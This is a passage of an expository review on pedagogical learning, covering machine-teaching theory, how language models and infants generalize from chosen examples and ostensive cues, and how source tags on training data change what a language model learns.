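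Shafto and colleagues tested the model with undergraduates in a "rectangle game". Participants acting as teachers saw a rectangle on a board and marked points to help someone else guess where it was. Per unit of area, 87% of the points they marked inside the rectangle were in corner regions, as the model predicts. Of the points they marked outside, 97% were in the band nearest the edge. Learners tended to draw rectangles with the points near the corners if they believed a teacher had chosen those points, but not otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because learners without a teacher picked their own points and then found out which were inside.

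### When nobody chose the examples

Suppose the rule is "red", and the overseer shows the first red object they find, which happens to be a red square. A literal learner that assumes weak sampling gives the true rule a probability of 1/3. The pedagogical learner gives it 1/6, because it assumes that an overseer teaching "red" would probably have chosen the red circle instead. Another round of this reasoning would lower the probability to 1/9.

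Training data contain many accidents like this. In the opening example, every approved answer was correct, long and confident. A pedagogical learner would notice that the overseer never approved a short answer and conclude that length was part of the rule. If the overseer had never thought about length, this learner would rely on that spurious feature more than a literal learner would. Assuming that examples were chosen to teach helps only when the overseer knows which features compete and chooses examples with them in mind.

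### How many examples a cooperative pair needs

In the classic theory, the overseer needs two examples to teach "red and square": a rejected red circle to rule out "red" and a rejected blue square to rule out "square". When the overseer chooses examples to teach and the learner assumes this, one approved red square is enough. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compares several models of teaching that allow the overseer to use fewer examples in this way.

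In recursive teaching, the overseer puts the rules in order, and each rule's examples only have to distinguish it from later rules. The overseer first teaches "red" with a red circle and "square" with a blue square. Only "red and square" remains, so a red square is enough to teach it. In preference-based teaching, the learner ranks the rules in advance and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. Here it would rank "red and square" above the other two. With a finite number of rules, recursive and preference-based teaching always need the same number of examples.

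Non-clashing teaching requires less of the overseer, who only has to avoid clashes between rules. Two rules clash if the examples for each also fit the other. If the overseer teaches "red" with a red circle and "red and square" with a red square, the rules don't clash, because the red circle doesn't fit "red and square", even though the red square fits both.

Mansouri and colleagues use a class of ten rules about five items to show that non-clashing teaching can need fewer examples than classic or recursive teaching. Five of the rules each approve a pair of neighbors on a ring (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on to 5 and 1). The other five each approve three items. Classic and recursive teaching both need up to three examples for this class, and non-clashing teaching needs two. The table shows how two approved items can teach the three-item rules.

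| Items the overseer approves | Rules that fit | Rule the learner adopts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | {1, 2, 4} and {2, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 4} |
| 2 and 5 | {2, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 5} | {2, 4, 5} |
| 3 and 5 | {2, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 5} | {2, 3, 5} |
| 1 and 3 | {1, 3, 5} and {1, 3, 4} | {1, 3, 5} |
| 1 and 4 | {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 4} | {1, 3, 4} |

In the first row, the learner rejects {2, 4, 5} because an overseer with that rule would have approved 2 and 5. Each rule in the last column beats the one that follows it, and the last rule beats the first. Preference-based teaching can't use this scheme because it relies on a fixed ranking, which can't contain a cycle. The earlier upper limit from the VC dimension applies to non-clashing teaching.

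### Ruling out private codes

If a learner may draw conclusions from the choice of examples, the teacher and learner could use a private code, such as the earlier one in which item 12 stands for rule 12. Goldman and Kearns guard against this by requiring a teaching set to work for every consistent learner, but that requirement would also rule out the inference about the red square.

In 1996 Goldman and Mathias proposed a weaker condition, which is now the usual one. If the overseer's examples lead the learner to a rule, adding more examples that fit the rule must not change the learner's choice. The code with item 12 fails, because adding a correctly labelled item 7 would make the message unreadable. Under this condition, an honest pair must also avoid clashes, in which the examples for rule A fit rule B and the examples for B fit A. A learner that saw both sets together would have to stay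 with A, because it would have the examples for A plus others that fit A. By the same argument it would have to stay with B, and it can't do both. Non-clashing teaching needs the fewest examples of any method that meets this condition and presents all the examples at once.

The overseer and the learner still need a shared convention. A learner that adopted the other rule in every row of the table would also meet the condition. It would learn perfectly from an overseer who followed the same convention, but would learn the wrong rule all five times from one who followed the original convention.

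Neural networks readily develop private codes. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017) trained a teacher network to pick examples and a student network to guess the concept. When the two were trained jointly, the student learned, but the examples made no sense to people. In principle, such a teacher could convey "dog" with a picture of a giraffe. The researchers then trained the student on random examples first, fixed it, and trained the teacher to help it. The student could no longer adapt to a code, so the teacher had to pick examples that were informative without one.

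One task used images that varied in size, color, shape and border, with one to three of these properties defining the concept. The sensible way to teach "red" with two images is to show two red objects that differ in everything else. The smallest teaching sets also begin with such a pair. The teacher trained in two steps chose pairs like this 87% of the time, compared with 36% for random selection and 0% for the jointly trained teacher. In a task with animal hierarchies, the two-step teacher always picked two images whose closest shared category was the target, while the jointly trained teacher did so at most 20% of the time.

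The sensible examples also helped people slightly. Forty people who saw two images from the two-step teacher classified new images with 76% accuracy, compared with 71% for 40 people who saw random ones. Milli and colleagues suggest that people paid too much attention to color, which would mean the teacher had chosen examples for a student with different expectations.

### Learning from the examples people write

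A pedagogical learner needs a realistic idea of how people teach. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) asked online workers to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits" or "ends in s". The workers saw the rules in plain English rather than as regular expressions, the notation programmers use for them. The 39 people whose data the researchers kept wrote as many examples as they liked and marked whether each one fitted the rule.

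They wrote between 1 and 13 examples per rule, and about 6.6% of the labels were wrong. Many of the non-fitting examples were small edits of fitting ones, such as 1234 after 12345. When the researchers grouped strings that were at most two edits apart, they found an average of 3.27 groups per set, compared with about five expected by chance. The first example was a fitting one in 102 groups and a non-fitting one in 28. Unlike most of the teachers of cartoon faces, these people produced something like the previous section's contrasting pairs without being instructed to. Being able to write strings freely may have made this easier.

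Ouyang and Frank then compared a literal and a pedagogical learner on the collected examples. The literal learner assumed that strings were chosen at random and mostly labeled correctly. The pedagogical learner also considered which sets of examples a helpful person would write for each possible rule. At best, it gave the correct rule a probability of about 0.8, compared with the literal learner's 0.25, and it never did noticeably worse. But both learners chose among only three rules, and the possible example sets were limited to those people had written. Considering every set a teacher might write for every possible rule would take far more computation.

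Human learners who saw the same examples sometimes read too much into them. Some thought the digits in the five-digit rule had to increase, an easy mistake if a teacher wrote 12345. Ouyang and Frank also suspect that wrong labels could be especially harmful to a learner that expects helpful examples.

### Which mistaken assumption costs more

An overseer may not know whether a learner is pedagogical, and a learner may not know whether the overseer is teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse for a robot that learns a goal from a person's demonstrations. A literal person just pursues the goal, and a pedagogical person acts in a way that makes the goal clear to a literal robot. Let $U$ be the payoff they share, with a subscript that shows who is pedagogical. Then

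$$U_{\text{both}} \ge U_{\text{person only}} \ge U_{\text{neither}} \ge U_{\text{robot only}} .$$

The proof has three steps. First, the pedagogical robot is by definition the best response to the pedagogical person, so it does at least as well with that person as the literal robot does. Second, the pedagogical person does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Third, the literal robot is the best response to the literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as the pedagogical robot does. The second and third steps imply that a literal robot with a pedagogical person does at least as well as a pedagogical robot with a literal person, whatever the task.

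The table illustrates this with the red-square case. It shows the learner's surprise at finding out the true rule, measured in bits and averaged over the three rules. A learner that gave the true rule a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit and one that gave it 1/4 scores 2 bits, so lower is better. The literal learner assumes strong sampling, and the pedagogical learner adds one round of reasoning.

| | Overseer picks a fitting object at random | Overseer picks to teach |
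|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Pedagogical learner | 1.10 | 0.54 |

The ranking holds, but much of the difference between 0.60 and 1.10 comes from the overseer, who gives better examples when teaching. A learner can't choose its overseer, so the relevant comparison is within each column. The learner does 0.10 bits worse if it mistakes a random overseer for a teacher, and 0.06 bits worse if it makes the opposite mistake. In this example, the pedagogical assumption helps on average only if the overseer is teaching more than about 60% of the time. The theorem doesn't establish which mistake is worse in general, but it does imply that the literal learner has the better worst case.

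Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who moved a character across a grid to a goal. Each of three tile colors was either safe or took away points, so the robot had to tell apart eight possible combinations. Participants in one group earned points only for their own moves. Those in the teaching group also earned the points that a later learner scored after watching them, and they often visited several safe colors or looped over safe tiles to show which colors were safe.

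Literal robots did significantly better with people who were teaching than pedagogical robots did with people who weren't. Even when people were teaching, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogical one, though the difference wasn't significant. In simulations with ideal teachers, the pedagogical robot had done better. The discrepancy is partly due to variation among people, since the pedagogical model was a better fit than the literal model for only 70% of the teaching group. Simulating that mixture lowered the pedagogical robot's accuracy to 90% and barely affected the literal robot's. The pedagogical robot would still have been ahead, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

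Giving the robot a more accurate model of people's behavior didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do but worse at working out what they want. They suggest that it may be more worthwhile to build robots that are simple to teach than robots that try to interpret teaching.

This seems to conflict with Ouyang and Frank's result, where the pedagogical learner was at least as good throughout. One likely reason is that Ouyang and Frank's learner compared its examples with sets that real people had written, while Milli and Dragan's robot relied on a formula for how people demonstrate. Two artificial agents have a further advantage because both can follow the formula. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) tested all four pairings of tutor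 and learner in a toy game of drawing colored balls, and the pair in which both agents reasoned about teaching did best.

### Language models reading examples in a prompt

In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues treated prompting as a teaching problem and asked which simple algorithmic concepts a language model can identify from a small set of examples. Later studies look at what models assume about how such examples were generated. Most use the number game, in which a computer program produces a few numbers between 1 and 100 and the player judges which other numbers the program might produce. This tests for strong sampling, since the program does not choose its numbers to teach the player.

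Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave the game to five models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o. People who see 93, 43, 83 and 53, for example, think of numbers ending in 3 rather than odd numbers. From 1 to 100, there are 10 numbers ending in 3 and 50 odd numbers, so under strong sampling the four examples favor the narrower rule by $5^4$, or 625 to 1. With a plain prompt, the models mostly showed no preference for the narrower rule, even with more examples. Llama-3-8B said yes to 85% of all the numbers it was asked about, compared with 24% for people. When the prompt listed the properties of each number, GPT-4o closely matched human judgments. It had already learned those properties but needed a prompt to consider them as candidate rules.

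o1-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, made the opposite mistake. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, found that it rarely generalized from a single number, whereas people generalized to nearby numbers and to numbers that fit rules such as multiples of 5. o1-mini was best described as a learner with no prior that picks whichever hypothesis makes the examples most likely, which after one number is the number itself. This takes the logic of strong sampling to an extreme that people avoid because of their prior beliefs.

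Newer models can also settle on a rule too quickly. In one item from *CogGym* (2026), a program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and the question is whether 41 is likely. Only 18% of the 11 people asked said yes. Every run of every model, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, said yes on the grounds that all the numbers are odd. Strong sampling would favor "from 15 to 39", which covers 25 numbers, over the 50 odd numbers by 8 to 1, unless the learner already found oddness much more plausible. The researchers selected this item because models and people disagreed sharply on it, so it doesn't show how models usually behave.

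None of these experiments varies whether someone meant to teach. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly whether models consider why someone is telling them something. *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares teaching and accidental exposure directly. A model translated a difficult sentence, then either received deliberate feedback from a teacher or accidentally saw the teacher's own attempt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed their confidence less after the deliberate feedback. That may be reasonable, because in competitive versions of the setup a teacher could have reason to mislead. But the experiment measures trust in the teacher, and provides little evidence about which feature of an example the model would generalize from. The models are also old, and there were only 30 trials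 per condition.

A more direct test would be to show a model a red square as an example of a made-up word. In one prompt, the overseer would say that a teacher picked the object to explain the word. In the other, the overseer would say that someone pulled it from a box and then checked whether the word applied. Both prompts would list the three possible rules. A learner that made the full inference would give a red circle a 1/6 chance of qualifying in the first case and 1/3 in the second. A model that gave the same answer to both prompts would not be taking the overseer's intention into account.

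The transformers that Bhattamishra and colleagues trained on teaching sets learned to make such inferences. Those transformers did poorly on random examples, making the mistake that Milli and Dragan warn about. But the transformer trained on both kinds of prompt succeeded, which suggests that a model can learn when to assume that examples were chosen to teach.

When the overseer is a language model, it matters whether it chooses examples well. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) reports that most of the models tested taught well and behaved most like an ideal teacher who works out what the learner doesn't know. Prompts that walked the models through this reasoning did not reliably improve their choices. An earlier test in Ross and Andreas's *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) was harder because the teacher had to discover each student's misconceptions. For instance,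 some simulated students multiplied fractions as if they were adding them, and others did the reverse. GPT-4 adapted somewhat to the students but did much worse than a program that explicitly inferred what each student believed. With human students, both were more effective than random examples.

### Learning by weight updates

All these tests concern learning within a prompt. *Compositional Exemplars for In-context Learning* (2023) calls learning *in-weights* when training changes the model's parameters. In that kind of learning, the formula that updates the parameters doesn't include the overseer's reasons for choosing an example, so a red square produces the same update whether the overseer chose it carefully or at random.

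The formula can still contain a sampling assumption. Suppose a model learns to judge objects, as a reward model judges answers. After a red square labeled "yes", all three rules predict the label perfectly, so training favors none of them, as in weak sampling. Now suppose the model learns to produce objects by imitating approved ones, as a language model does when it trains on demonstrations. A model that follows "red" and produces red squares and red circles equally often gives each red square in the data a probability of 1/2, while one that produces only red squares gives it a probability of 1. Imitation therefore favors the narrower behavior by one bit per example, just as strong sampling does. If all the demonstrations are long, a model that imitates them will learn to write long answers even if the overseer never cared about length.

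Neither kind of training includes pedagogical sampling, because that requires the learner to consider what the overseer could have shown instead. An overseer can still choose data to suit the learner, as in machine teaching. *Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (2026) describes a system that finds gaps in a smaller model's knowledge and organizes synthetic training data around them. *The Strongest Teacher Is Not Always the Best Teacher* (2026) found that when several models answer a question correctly, the strongest model's answer isn't necessarily the best training data for a given student.

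## How infants and children respond to signs that they are being taught

A pedagogical learner does better than a literal one only if someone is teaching, so it needs a way to tell when that is the case. People usually signal that they are about to teach by making eye contact, saying the learner's name or changing their tone of voice. Each of these is an ostensive cue, a sign that the communicator is addressing the recipient. Much of the research on such cues concerns babies and young children, who can't yet follow much explanation in words.

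### The theory of natural pedagogy

Csibra and Gergely (2009), in *Natural pedagogy*, start from a problem that infants share with machine-learning models. A single observation concerns one object at one time and place, but the learner has to apply it elsewhere. Statistical learning needs many observations for this. Yet someone who watches you open a milk carton once has learned how to open that kind of carton. Csibra and Gergely propose that human communication evolved partly to allow such shortcuts, and that infants are ready to use them. Their theory makes three claims:

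- Infants are sensitive to ostensive cues.
- After such a cue, infants expect the adult to refer to something, and they look for it, for example by following the adult's gaze.
- Infants take what the adult conveys as general knowledge about a kind of thing, and not just as a fact about this object here and now.

Some of these claims could be true without the others, since infants could notice the cues and follow the adult's gaze without generalizing any differently. In *Pedagogy Week*, a discussion on the website Cognition and Culture, Gergely says that infants assume by default that the information is general, unless something in the context narrows it.

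### Noticing the cue

Newborns look longer at a face that looks straight at them than at one that looks away. Csibra and Gergely note that this preference disappears if the face is upside down. Newborns also prefer infant-directed speech (the high, singsong way adults talk to babies) to ordinary adult speech, even if their parents are deaf.

Heyes (2016), in *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy*, accepts that infants pay special attention to cues such as direct gaze and infant-directed speech, but doubts that they inherit a specific readiness for teaching. In the newborn studies, the faces with direct gaze also matched the general layout of a face better, partly because the dark areas of the eyes were larger, so the babies may have preferred the more facelike picture. Newborns showed no preference for direct gaze when the face was at an angle, and many four-month-olds in another study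 looked longer at averted gaze. Hearing matures first for high frequencies, so babies may like infant-directed speech because they hear it better.

The theory also counts an adult's prompt response to the infant as an ostensive cue, a sign that the infant is being taught. But bobwhite quail chicks are also more likely to approach a maternal call that has previously answered their distress calls. Heyes concludes that an attraction to responsive partners probably evolved for social bonding. On this view, infants learn what eye contact predicts by interacting with adults, and their receptivity to teaching comes largely from culture.

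### Following the adult's gaze

The main evidence that infants expect an adult to refer to something comes from a 2008 study by Senju and Csibra. Six-month-olds watched videos of an actor turning toward one of two objects. They followed the actor's gaze if the actor had first made eye contact, but not if a moving cartoon had covered the actor's lowered head. In a second experiment, all the infants saw the cartoon, and those who also heard infant-directed speech followed the actor's gaze.

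Heyes points out that the actor in the first experiment turned from looking straight ahead after eye contact but from looking down after the cartoon. Infants may have found the turn from looking down harder to track, though the speech experiment shows that they could track it at least some of the time.

Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014), in *Is ostension any more than attention?*, tested whether any eye-catching action would lead infants to follow an adult's gaze. They showed 22 six-month-olds an actor who looked at them, shivered with lowered eyes, nodded, nodded while looking at them, or did nothing. The actor then turned to one of two toys. Infants followed the actor's gaze after eye contact and also after shivering, but not when the actor had done nothing. The researchers concluded that a central part of natural pedagogy is false and that general attention to people explains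 the earlier result.

Csibra, Hernik and colleagues, in *For the record*, replied that this analysis used a lenient statistical test and overstated the effect sizes by more than a factor of two. Under the stricter test that such studies normally use, only the results for eye contact remain significant. But the correction does little to show that the two cues differ, because doubling the reported p-values gives about 0.044 for eye contact and 0.054 for shivering, just either side of the usual threshold of 0.05.

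Their objections to the design are more serious. Each infant saw all five actions, so the effect of one could have carried over to the next. Infants also looked at the actor's face for at least a quarter of a second less when the actor did nothing, so they may have missed the start of the turn. Two members of Szufnarowska's team later addressed the carry-over problem by showing each of 94 six-month-olds only one condition. Infants again followed the actor's gaze whether or not the actor showed signs of wanting to communicate.

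Senju also worked on a later experiment, reported in *Physiological arousal explains infant gaze following in various social contexts* (Ishikawa, Senju and colleagues, 2022), that gives each side some support. Forty-one infants aged six to nine months first watched an actor whose gaze either predicted where an object would appear or pointed the wrong way. The same actor then made eye contact, shivered with closed eyes or sat still with closed eyes before turning to one of two toys. The table shows how often infants' first look from the actor's face to a toy went to the toy the actor was looking at. Chance is 50%.

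| Actor's action before turning | Actor with reliable gaze | Actor with unreliable gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Made eye contact | 67% | 65% |
| Shivered | 61% | 47% |
| Sat still | 60% | 48% |

Eye contact was better than shivering at getting infants to follow the actor's gaze, even though infants looked at the face for about as long in each condition. But infants also followed the gaze of a reliable actor who had given no ostensive cue, so gaze following does not require such cues. Eye contact and reliability each raised the infants' heart rate slightly, and in a statistical model this rise accounted for the effects of both. Ishikawa and colleagues suggest that heart rate reflects how rewarding infants expect following the gaze to be. They did not manipulate heart rate directly, so arousal may accompany the decision to follow without causing it.

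Culture doesn't seem to affect gaze following much. *Learning Process of Gaze Following* describes a successful replication of Senju and Csibra's result with infants aged five to seven months in Vanuatu. Gredebäck, Astor and colleagues (2025), in *Infant Gaze Following Is Stable Across Markedly Different Cultures*, found that 809 nine-month-olds in Uganda, Zimbabwe, Sweden and Bhutan followed gaze to a similar degree. These results are some evidence that gaze following doesn't depend on a particular style of parenting, although infants in all these places presumably often see people looking at interesting things.

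Getting infants to look at an object may not be enough for them to learn about it. In *Ostension affects infant learning more than attention*, Okumura, Kanakogi and colleagues (2020) tested 140 nine-month-olds with ostensive cues and with signals that merely attracted attention. Both made infants more likely to follow an adult's gaze, but infants did not learn well about the object when the signal only attracted attention. By contrast, in *Domain general learning*, Barry, Graf Estes and Rivera (2015) used either a person or a rectangle to direct 55 nine-month-olds toward one visual sequence and away from a distracting one. Infants learned the pattern about equally well with either cue. *Do the Eyes Have It?*, a systematic review, found only a few direct comparisons between eye gaze and other ways of attracting attention, and their results were inconsistent.

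### Remembering what an object is or where it was

If infants expect to learn about a kind of object, they should remember what the object looks like, because its appearance will help them recognize others like it and its current position usually won't. Yoon, Johnson and Csibra (2008), in *Communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, tested this prediction with 24 nine-month-olds.

In the communicative videos, an actress looked at the infant, said "Hey baby!" and pointed at an unfamiliar object out of her reach. In the other videos, she looked at the object, said "What's this?" in a normal voice and reached for it. Screens then hid the object for a few seconds. When they opened, the object was unchanged, had moved or had been replaced by a different one. Infants tend to look longer at things that surprise them, so a long look at a change suggests they remembered what had changed.

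After the communicative videos, infants looked longer when the object had turned into a different one. After the other videos, they looked longer when it had moved. The cue apparently determined whether they remembered the object's identity or its location.

Silverstein, Gliga and colleagues (2019), in *Probing communication-induced memory biases in preverbal infants*, preregistered two attempts to replicate this. They made the two gestures last equally long, because in the original study's example videos the actress pointed for 6.8 seconds but reached for only 4.5. In their first experiment, infants' first looks were longer when the object had been replaced with a different one, whichever video they had seen. Only six of the 24 infants showed the original pattern, and four showed the reverse.

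Csibra then told Silverstein and colleagues that the original screens had hidden the object for three seconds, not the five reported in the published paper, and that the original study had excluded every infant who looked away at any point while the object was hidden. None of the infants in the first replication would have met that standard. Silverstein and colleagues corrected both points in a second experiment and had to test 79 infants to get usable data from 24. This time they found no sign that infants had remembered either feature. The data were about four times as likely if the type of video made no difference as if it did.

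These infants showed no memory of the object at all, so the second experiment may be better evidence about the method than about ostensive cues. Other experiments have found part of the original effect. *Eye Contact Affects Object Representation in 9-Month-Old Infants* (Okumura, Kobayashi and Itakura, 2016) used a live adult instead of videos and varied only eye contact. *An object memory bias induced by communicative reference* (Marno, Davelaar and Csibra) tested adults. The table uses Silverstein and colleagues' summary of what participants in each experiment remembered.

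| Experiment | Participants | Without the communicative cue | With the communicative cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 24 infants | Location | Identity |
| Okumura and colleagues (2016) | 28 infants | Both | Identity |
| Marno and colleagues, two studies | 24 and 80 adults | Both | Identity |
| Silverstein and colleagues, first experiment | 24 infants | Identity | Identity |
| Silverstein and colleagues, second experiment | 24 infants | Neither | Neither |

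In the second and third rows, people remembered the object's identity with or without the cue, and the cue only made them worse at remembering its location. So even if the effect is real, the cue may work by making one feature less memorable rather than making the other more memorable.

*Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* reports a successful replication of the 2016 experiment. Infants also showed the bias toward identity when they watched two adults make eye contact with each other, although neither adult looked at the infant. This second result is hard to explain if the cue works only as a sign to infants that someone is addressing them, unless they also learn from lessons intended for others.

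### Searching in the wrong place

Ignoring location can cause infants to make mistakes. In a classic task, an adult repeatedly hides a toy in container A and lets the infant retrieve it, then hides it in container B while the infant watches. Infants under about a year old often search in A. The usual explanations are that they can't suppress a practiced movement or can't remember the new location.

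Topál and colleagues (2008), in *Infants' Perseverative Search Errors Are Induced by Pragmatic Misinterpretation*, suspected that infants search the wrong container partly because of how the adult behaves while hiding the toy. The adult normally talks to the infant and makes eye contact. When the adult hid the toy without these cues, the share of ten-month-olds' searches that went to the wrong container fell from 81% to 41%. Csibra and Gergely argue that infants mistake the hiding game for a lesson, such as "this container is where these toys belong". A pedagogical learner makes the same kind of mistake with examples that nobody chose for teaching.

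The remaining 41% shows that the error also has other causes. Attention could explain part of the difference too, because an adult who talks to an infant while hiding a toy gives the infant a face to look at instead of the container. A later experiment found the same effect of ostensive cues in dogs but not in wolves. Heyes thinks that when dogs behave like infants in social tasks, they do so because both have learned from people who guide them.

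### Personal tastes and shared ones

A person who smiles at one object and grimaces at another could be expressing a personal taste or showing that one object is good and the other bad. *Communicating Shared Knowledge in Infancy* (Egyed, Király and Gergely, 2013) tested which meaning 18-month-olds would infer. An adult either addressed the infant first or did not, then reacted with pleasure to one object and disgust to another. Either the same adult or a different one then asked the infant for an object.

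If the first adult had addressed them, infants tended to give the new person the object that adult had liked. If the adult had not addressed them, they used the preference only when choosing for that adult. They had noticed and remembered the preference in both cases, so the difference is hard to attribute to attention alone. Being addressed seems to have changed how many people they thought the preference applied to.

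### Preschoolers and the magnetic block

Older children also apply a fact more widely when an adult presents it as a lesson. *Preschoolers Use Intentional and Pedagogical Cues to Guide Inductive Inferences and Exploration* (Butler and Markman, 2012) reports three experiments with 224 children. An adult introduced an unfamiliar object by a made-up name, and the child then saw the object, which had a hidden magnet, pick up paper clips. The adult made this happen by accident, on purpose without addressing the child, or as a demonstration for the child. The child could then play with other objects that looked the same but had no magnet.

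Four-year-olds who had seen the demonstration tried harder to make the other objects work than those who had seen the adult pick up paper clips by accident or for the adult's own purposes. This is what one would expect if the demonstration had led them to believe that all objects with that name could pick up paper clips. Three-year-olds generalized strongly from both deliberate versions, whether or not the adult had addressed them. The children saw the same evidence about the object in each condition, so the difference must come from how the adult produced it. The results also suggest that children learn to distinguish teaching from other deliberate actions between the ages of three and four, at least in this task.

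The children who persisted longest were wrong, because the experimenters had given them objects without magnets. Outside the laboratory, trusting a teacher in this way would usually save children from having to test every object themselves.

### The cost of teaching one function

In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) gave preschoolers a toy with several hidden functions. An adult who seemed to know the toy showed one group that pulling a tube made it squeak. A second group saw an adult who seemed to find the squeak by chance, and a third saw no demonstration. A fourth got the same lesson as the first, but the adult broke off and left immediately afterwards.

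Children who had received the complete lesson mostly played with the squeaker and found fewer of the other functions than children in the other three groups, who explored more broadly. The Bayesian account of teaching predicts this, because a knowledgeable teacher who shows one function and then stops has probably shown everything worth knowing, while a teacher who has to leave early may have had more to show. The children with the interrupted lesson had also received ostensive cues, so the cues alone did not narrow their exploration.

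In a second experiment, overhearing the lesson restricted children's exploration if the adult was teaching another child, but not if the learner was another adult. One explanation is that children expect other children to need the same information they do, while a teacher might leave out what an adult already knows.

An overseer could have the same problem with a learner that understands teaching. If the overseer presents one correct answer as a lesson in good answers and doesn't mention relevance, the learner might conclude that relevance doesn't matter, because a careful teacher would have mentioned it.

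### Which part of an action to copy

Experiments on imitation come closest to testing whether a cue can direct a learner to one feature among several. Csibra and Gergely describe one in which an adult makes a toy mouse hop across a table into a house. Toddlers usually put the mouse in the house but often don't make it hop. If the adult first tells them that the mouse lives in the house, they copy the hopping more often. Csibra and Gergely argue that because the toddlers already know the destination from what the adult said, they conclude that the adult must be demonstrating something else.

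The toddlers saw the same movement in both cases, but the information they already had differed. They identified the relevant feature by working out what was new, much as a pedagogical learner compares an example with others the teacher could have shown.

In a 2002 experiment, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. They were more likely to use their own heads if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. A common interpretation is that the infants inferred she had a reason to use her head when her hands were free, but had no choice when they were occupied. In 2013, Király, Csibra and Gergely found this difference only when the adult had first made eye contact and called the infant by name. This suggests that these cues helped infants decide whether using the head was part of the lesson.

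Heyes gives several reasons for doubt. Infants who received the cues sat at the table opposite the adult, while the others watched from a play area two meters away and then moved to the table for the test. The second group probably had a worse view, and such changes of setting are known to impair infants' imitation. In another study, Beisert and colleagues first let infants get used to seeing the adult wrapped in the blanket. These infants copied the head movement just as often when her hands were occupied as when they were free, which suggests that the unfamiliar blanket had distracted the infants in the original experiment.

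Even a clear cue did not outweigh what infants had found out for themselves. Heyes cites an experiment in which 18-month-olds who had already discovered that they could turn on a light by hand did not copy an adult who turned it on with her head, even though her hands were free and she gave ostensive cues.

### Selecting a feature or widening a lesson

The evidence is stronger that an ostensive cue affects how widely children apply a lesson than that it helps them identify which property to learn. In each of the experiments on preferences and magnetic blocks, all the children had evidence of the same property, but those the adult had addressed extended it to more people or objects. Children did not need the cue to identify the property, because the adult's expression showed it in one experiment and the paper clips showed it in the other.

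The memory experiments are the main evidence that a cue can also affect which feature infants learn, and attempts to replicate them have had mixed results. Even if the effect is real, it favors a whole class of features, those that an object keeps when someone moves it, which includes both color and shape. An adult who makes eye contact and holds up a red square gives the infant a reason to remember what it looks like, but doesn't indicate whether the lesson is about red things or squares.

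To test whether the cue also affects which feature children generalize from, researchers would have to offer them two features that are equally likely to be general. For instance, they could show a red square that makes a sound, with or without addressing the child, and see whether the child expects the sound from a red circle or a blue square. If the cue affects only how widely children generalize, it should make them try more of the new objects without changing their preference for color or shape. A few words of explanation, contrast, or pointing to a part of the object could still change that preference. An overseer who tags training data can name the intended feature in the tag, whereas eye contact alone apparently can't indicate it.

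## Tagging training data so that a model learns more or less from it

A weight update depends on all the text the model reads, but not on the overseer's reasons for choosing an example. An overseer can therefore add a tag to an example, such as a source label or an instruction, that may change what the model learns from the rest of the text. Some tags make a model learn more from the data and others less.

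### Random strings as a sign of reliability

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a language model can learn which source to trust. They replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with made-up aliases. The training texts were either definitions that linked an alias to a name or questions and answers about an alias. Each definition started with one of two tags, which were random six-character strings. In the first stage of fine-tuning, definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and definitions with the other tag never did. The second stage contained only definitions, all about new people.

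| Stage | Tag | Example of a definition | Example of a question and answer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | xyz is Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | Unreliable | abc is Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | Reliable | bgn is Darwin | none |
| 2 | Unreliable | qwe is Curie | none |

The researchers then asked questions about the people from the second stage. The model's answers matched the definitions more often when the definitions had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences small but significant. The main experiment averages 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The second stage contained no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model learned to reproduce both kinds of definition equally well, so the tags affected only how much it used the definitions elsewhere. The researchers call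 this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later data.

The effect depended on how often the tags were right. When they were right half the time, the model ignored them. When they were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on false definitions with the reliable tag than on true definitions with the unreliable one, even though the training answers contradicted the false definitions. So an overseer whose "reliable" tag is nearly always right could still teach a model the few false claims that carry the tag.

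Krasheninnikov and colleagues got their main result with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In the same model family, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and grew with size. It was weaker with larger batches (more examples per update) and nearly vanished when one batch held the whole dataset. But the models also answered every kind of question worse with large batches, so batch size may not affect the use of tags specifically. A weak version of the effect appeared in a small transformer without pretraining, and it also appeared in an image network.

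The result of one control is hard to explain. The researchers gave some of the second-stage definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better if the definition had carried this new tag than if it had carried the reliable one. This could mean that the first stage mostly taught the model to discount the unreliable source. However, when the researchers merged the two stages, the model did better with the reliable tag.

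### How a tag can change an update

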